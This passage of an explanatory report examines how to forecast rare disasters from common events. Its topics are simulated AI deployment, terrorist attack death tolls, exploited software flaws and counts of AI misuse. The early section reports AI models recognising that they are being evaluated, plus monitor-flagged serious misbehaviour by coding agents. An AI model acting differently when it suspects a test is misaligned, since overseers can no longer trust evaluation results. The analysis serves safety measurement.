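| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning considered grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

By all three measures, the simulation was much closer to real use than tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour were. The detector's results show that traditional tests are easy to recognise, but not that the model recognised them while answering. On a set of competition maths problems, the detector classified 99.9% of the transcripts as tests, but only 1.5% contained reasoning about grading or monitoring. Counting written reasoning may undercount recognition, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

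A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors are one thing that makes the model suspect it is being tested, in both real use and simulation. If so, a simulator that produces too many or too few errors could change how often the model suspects a test.

The match was less close for a later model working as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes simulations of 54,218 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 runs by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last figure is only a rough baseline because several models produced that traffic.

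When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had shown evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, but this check can't exclude runs in which Astra recognised the simulation without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an outside safety group, had only a few days to test Astra and saw even more evaluation awareness in its own scenarios. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence in either direction. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in the next version, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra.

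### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it, but if people held 10 million conversations a day, it would happen about once a day.

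They suggest extending the method to such failures with guided sampling, but warn that even this would not be enough if a new model's abilities create dangers that old conversations wouldn't trigger. For example, if the old model couldn't manage a company's servers, people would have had little reason to ask it to, so its conversations would contain few requests that could lead the new model to wipe the servers.

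## Deliberate misuse: from common small attacks to rare large ones

Some of the disasters people fear from AI would be deliberate. The death tolls of terrorist attacks follow a fairly regular pattern, even though attackers choose what to attempt, so small attacks may be some guide to large ones. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used that pattern to estimate how likely an attack as deadly as the 11 September 2001 attack on New York had been.

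Researchers used scaling, with smaller attacks as the proxy events. They fitted a curve to the sizes of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, and extended it to 2,749 deaths, the number killed in the 2001 New York attack. The next largest attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people.

### A power law for death tolls

The curve is a power law, in which multiplying the death toll by a fixed factor always divides the number of attacks by a fixed factor. Among attacks that killed at least 10 people,

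share that killed at least x = (x / 10)^(1 − α), with α ≈ 2.4.

Attacks that kill ten times as many people are therefore about 25 times rarer. The database has 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, which gives these expected numbers.

| Deaths | Expected attacks, 1968–2007 |
|---|---|
| At least 10 | 994 |
| At least 100 | 40 |
| At least 500 | 4.2 |
| At least 1,000 | 1.6 |
| At least 2,749 | 0.38 |

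If attacks are independent, the chance of at least one as large as New York's is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

Including the smallest attacks made the estimate worse. When Clauset and Woodard fitted one power law to all the deadly attacks, the estimate dropped to 18%. That curve implied that 4.0% of attacks would kill at least 10 people, but 7.5% did. More than 90% of the attacks were too small to follow the same curve as the large ones.

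### The bootstrap and the choice of curve

The 32% comes from treating α as known exactly. The probability would be 49% if α were 2.3 and 20% if it were 2.5. To allow for this uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap, which reuses the data to show how much an estimate might vary by chance.

1. Remove the New York attack, then draw a new set of attacks of the same size at random from the rest, allowing repeats.
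2. Fit the curve to the new set.
3. Calculate the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and average the results.

In tests on artificial data that followed a power law, the average estimate was within a few percent of the truth once there were about 100 events. But a bootstrap does not measure the error from choosing the wrong curve, so Clauset and Woodard also tried a log-normal and a stretched exponential, which both eventually fall faster than a power law. Statistical tests did not establish which of the three curves fitted best. Clauset and Woodard also repeated the power-law estimate with different data.

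| Curve and data | Estimated chance | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, at least 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, program chooses where the tail starts | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |
| Power law, separate curve for each type of weapon | 56% | 34% to 84% |
| Power law, international attacks only | 48% | 31% to 61% |
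| Power law, a second database | 53% | 12% to 85% |

The headline range of 11% to 35% covers only the first four rows. The international row shows how imprecise these estimates are. A large international attack can't be more likely than a large attack of any kind, so the estimates of 48% for international attacks and 35% for all attacks can't both be right, although their intervals overlap. The second database uses a broader definition of terrorism and includes a 1994 massacre in Rwanda that killed 1,180 people. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimate was 3% when the program set the start of the tail and 23% when the tail started at 10 deaths.

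Clauset and Woodard asked whether the New York attack was a statistical fluke, which they defined as an event with a chance of about 1% or less. Every estimate is above that, so the attack was not a fluke by their definition, whichever curve is right. A range of 11% to 56% would be much less useful to an insurer setting a price.

The forecast also depends on the number of future attacks. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least 10 people stayed at about 8%. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the three curves gave a 19% to 46% chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 between 2012 and 2021. The range was 4% to 12% at 400 a year and 64% to 94% at 10,000. One decade can hardly test such forecasts, because even at 2,000 attacks a year, a decade without such an attack is more likely than not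 under all three curves.

### Do large attacks have different causes?

The September 11 attacks required trained pilots and several coordinated hijackings, neither of which a market bombing needs. If the largest attacks need different organisation, money and skills, the record of small attacks may be a poor guide to how often the largest ones happen.

Clauset and Woodard answer that the pattern is too regular for that. It persisted over 40 years as terrorist groups disappeared and suicide attacks became more common, and it didn't seem to depend on the type of weapon or on a group's size, age or experience. In their *Rejoinder* (2013) to critics, they add that the power law is the only one of these curves with published explanations of how it could arise, though researchers disagree about which explanation, if any, is right. They conclude that large and small attacks may come from largely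 the same social and political processes.

The regularity is good evidence for attacks of up to about 500 deaths. Between 500 and 2,749 deaths, there is nothing to check the curve against. Suppose a separate kind of plot, unrelated to ordinary terrorism, produces one attack per century on the scale of New York's. Over 40 years, this would add 0.4 to the expected number of such attacks and raise the chance of at least one from 32% to 54%, without changing the record of smaller attacks. The curve could also overestimate the risk, if larger plots involve more people and the police catch a larger share of these plots.

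The evidence is thinnest for chemical and biological weapons, the ones that worry people most, because attacks with them have been rare at every size. The estimated chance for these attacks was 2.3%, with an interval from zero to 8.5%. Clauset and Woodard urge strong caution in using the figures for individual weapons as forecasts.

Their critics also questioned whether attacks are independent, as Paddock (2013) notes in an *Editorial* introducing the debate. Mohler's *Discussion* (2013) cites self-exciting models, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. If the largest attacks always came in pairs and the expected number stayed at 0.38, the chance of seeing any would fall from 32% to 17%, but at least two would occur whenever any did.

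### The share of software flaws that attackers use

Computer security has a simpler ratio between common and rare events. Researchers give software flaws public identification numbers, and attackers exploit only a small share of them. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The figures come from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI.

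The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited barely changed during the year. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck listed 495 flaws as exploited in the first half of the year, or about 1.4%. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 1,363 exploited flaws out of 100,222 recorded by VulnCheck by 13 November, also about 1.4%. These figures imply that about 35,000 flaws were recorded by the end of June and 65,000 since then.

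Applying the 1.4% to those 65,000 would have predicted about 910 more exploited flaws, and VulnCheck listed about 870. That is a good forecast for a period in which the number of flaws recorded each month more than doubled.

The 2.7% share from the second half of 2023 would have given a much worse estimate of about 2,700 exploited flaws in 2026, twice the actual number. As with Heinrich's accident triangle, a ratio that looks fixed in one period can be quite different in another.

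The list behind the 1.4% includes flaws recorded in earlier years that attackers have only now started to use, so the figure is not the chance that attackers will exploit a newly recorded flaw. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) lists 884 exploited flaws for 2025, about 1.8% of the number recorded that year. Only 422 of them, about 1% of the flaws recorded in 2025, were themselves recorded that year, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*.

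On another list, the US government's list of exploited flaws, the ratio of exploited to recorded flaws fell by about a third in a year. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that recorded flaws rose 105% and listed ones 37%, using figures from Cisco's security researchers. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* calls the government's list conservative because it reflects mainly what US federal agencies can see.

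### What could keep the share steady, or end it

The share would stay the same if AI found more of the kinds of flaw that people used to find, and attackers used them at the same rate. There is some evidence for the first condition, as Cisco's researchers say AI has found known types of flaw faster but no new type. Of 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

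The second part is harder to explain, because attackers don't need more flaws just because more exist. Hinton reports that attackers reuse the same few flaws against many organisations. In the first half of 2026, they exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 and 194 in Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025. If attackers' needs limit how many flaws they exploit, the share of recorded flaws exploited should fall whenever researchers record more.

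AI may have raised that limit by making attackers faster. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They found that attackers were getting better at using AI to study software updates and work out which flaws the updates fix. The share may therefore have held steady in 2026 because defenders' searches and attackers' exploits happened to speed up at similar rates.

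Changes in record-keeping could also change the ratio. Epoch AI (2026) notes that the Linux project gained the right to number its own flaws in 2024 and then numbered thousands of bug fixes. That lowers the share of numbered flaws that are exploited without making anyone safer. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, never divides one by the other.

The share could rise again if the surge in new flaws ends. Cisco's researchers expect discoveries to level off once AI has worked through the backlog of old code. Attackers could still use years of recorded flaws, so the number of exploited flaws might stay high while the number of new ones fell.

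Even a perfectly stable share would not give the rate of disasters, because the lists count a flaw that attackers used once to vandalise a website the same as one they used to shut down a hospital.

### Counting misuse of AI models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people who misuse their models. Such companies can count the requests their filters flag, the accounts they ban and the campaigns they disrupt. One count can rise while another falls, because one campaign may use hundreds of accounts and one account may send thousands of requests.

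All of them depend on detection. If a company bans 1,000 accounts one year and 2,000 the next, misuse may have doubled, or there may have been 10,000 misusers in both years and the company caught 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second.

Detection also skews the count toward careless misusers, who are easier to catch. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 misusers are careless and 100 are skilled, and the company catches and bans 20% of the careless ones and 1% of the skilled ones. It bans 1,980 careless misusers and one skilled one. Skilled attackers, who are the most likely to cause a catastrophe, make up 1% of misusers but only 0.05% of bans, so an analyst who relied on the bans would underestimate their share by a factor of 20.

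A flagged request reveals little about what the person will do next. Most of the GPT-5.4 users in Williams and colleagues' data who got help with violent crime presumably never attacked anyone, and counting them doesn't show how often such help leads to a catastrophic attack.

Clauset and Woodard could avoid that problem because their database gave a death toll for each attack, and they fit a curve to those tolls. A banned account has no death toll, and if the company stopped an attack in time, nobody knows how many people it would have hurt. An analyst would have to estimate that number, much as nuclear engineers estimate how close a malfunction came to damaging a reactor core. The terrorism data have the opposite gap because they leave out prevented attacks, so Clauset and Woodard's estimates assume that prevention will work about as well as it did in the past.

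Companies' counts also leave out people who download a model's weights and run it on their own computers. An analyst would have to add the risk from these users separately, and counts of banned accounts would not help to estimate it.

### Attackers adapt

Attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to safety measures. Suppose 1,000 people each successfully misused a chatbot once last month, 900 of them with the same trick. The developer trains a new model to resist the trick and tests it on last month's conversations. In the test, 100 attacks succeed, a 90% reduction. But if 600 of the 900 attackers switch to another method that works just as well, 700 attacks will succeed after release, seven times the forecast.

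If the filters don't detect the new method, flagged requests will fall too, and the fix will look even better. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the riskiest prompts have the same weakness because they assume that attackers don't adapt.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, someone who sends the prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The average failure rate per request is therefore a poor measure of the risk from a determined attacker, who can choose both the prompt and the number of attempts.

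### Successful methods spread

Failures cluster when users copy a method that works. Suppose a company checks a million requests and finds no successful misuse of some kind. By the rule of three, the rate should be below 3 per million. Then one user finds a working method and posts it online, and 5,000 people use it within the next million requests. The rate is now more than 1,600 times the ceiling. The rule failed because all 5,000 successes came from one discovery, so they weren't independent. The company's check had effectively measured how often someone makes such a discovery.

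Software attacks already spread in this way. Cornelißen cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that 88% of attacks on flaws with a published working demonstration began within 48 hours of the demonstration's release.

Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that in November 2026 researchers published more than 100 flaws in a widely used medical records program. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of the program, and attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within a day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. The 12 addresses are a better starting point than the 1,000 attacks for estimating how many groups are attacking. None of the flaws was on the US government's list, so anyone relying on it would have counted no attacks.

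### New abilities

Past misuse also reflects what older models could do. If a new model lets ordinary criminals do something that once took a team of experts, the old ratio of small attacks to large ones may no longer apply.

The terrorism figures show how hard such a change could be to notice. Suppose a new technology made attacks deadlier, lowering α from 2.4 to 2.2, but the number of attacks with at least 10 deaths stayed at 994 over 40 years.

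| | α = 2.4 | α = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with at least 10 deaths | 994 | 994 |
| Attacks with at least 100 deaths | 40 | 63 |
| Expected attacks with at least 2,749 deaths | 0.38 | 1.18 |
| Chance of at least one that large | 32% | 69% |

The expected number of attacks on the scale of the one in New York triples, while the rates of the most common events in the table don't change. The only early sign is the increase in attacks with at least 100 deaths, from about one a year to three every two years. Distinguishing that increase from chance would take many years of data.
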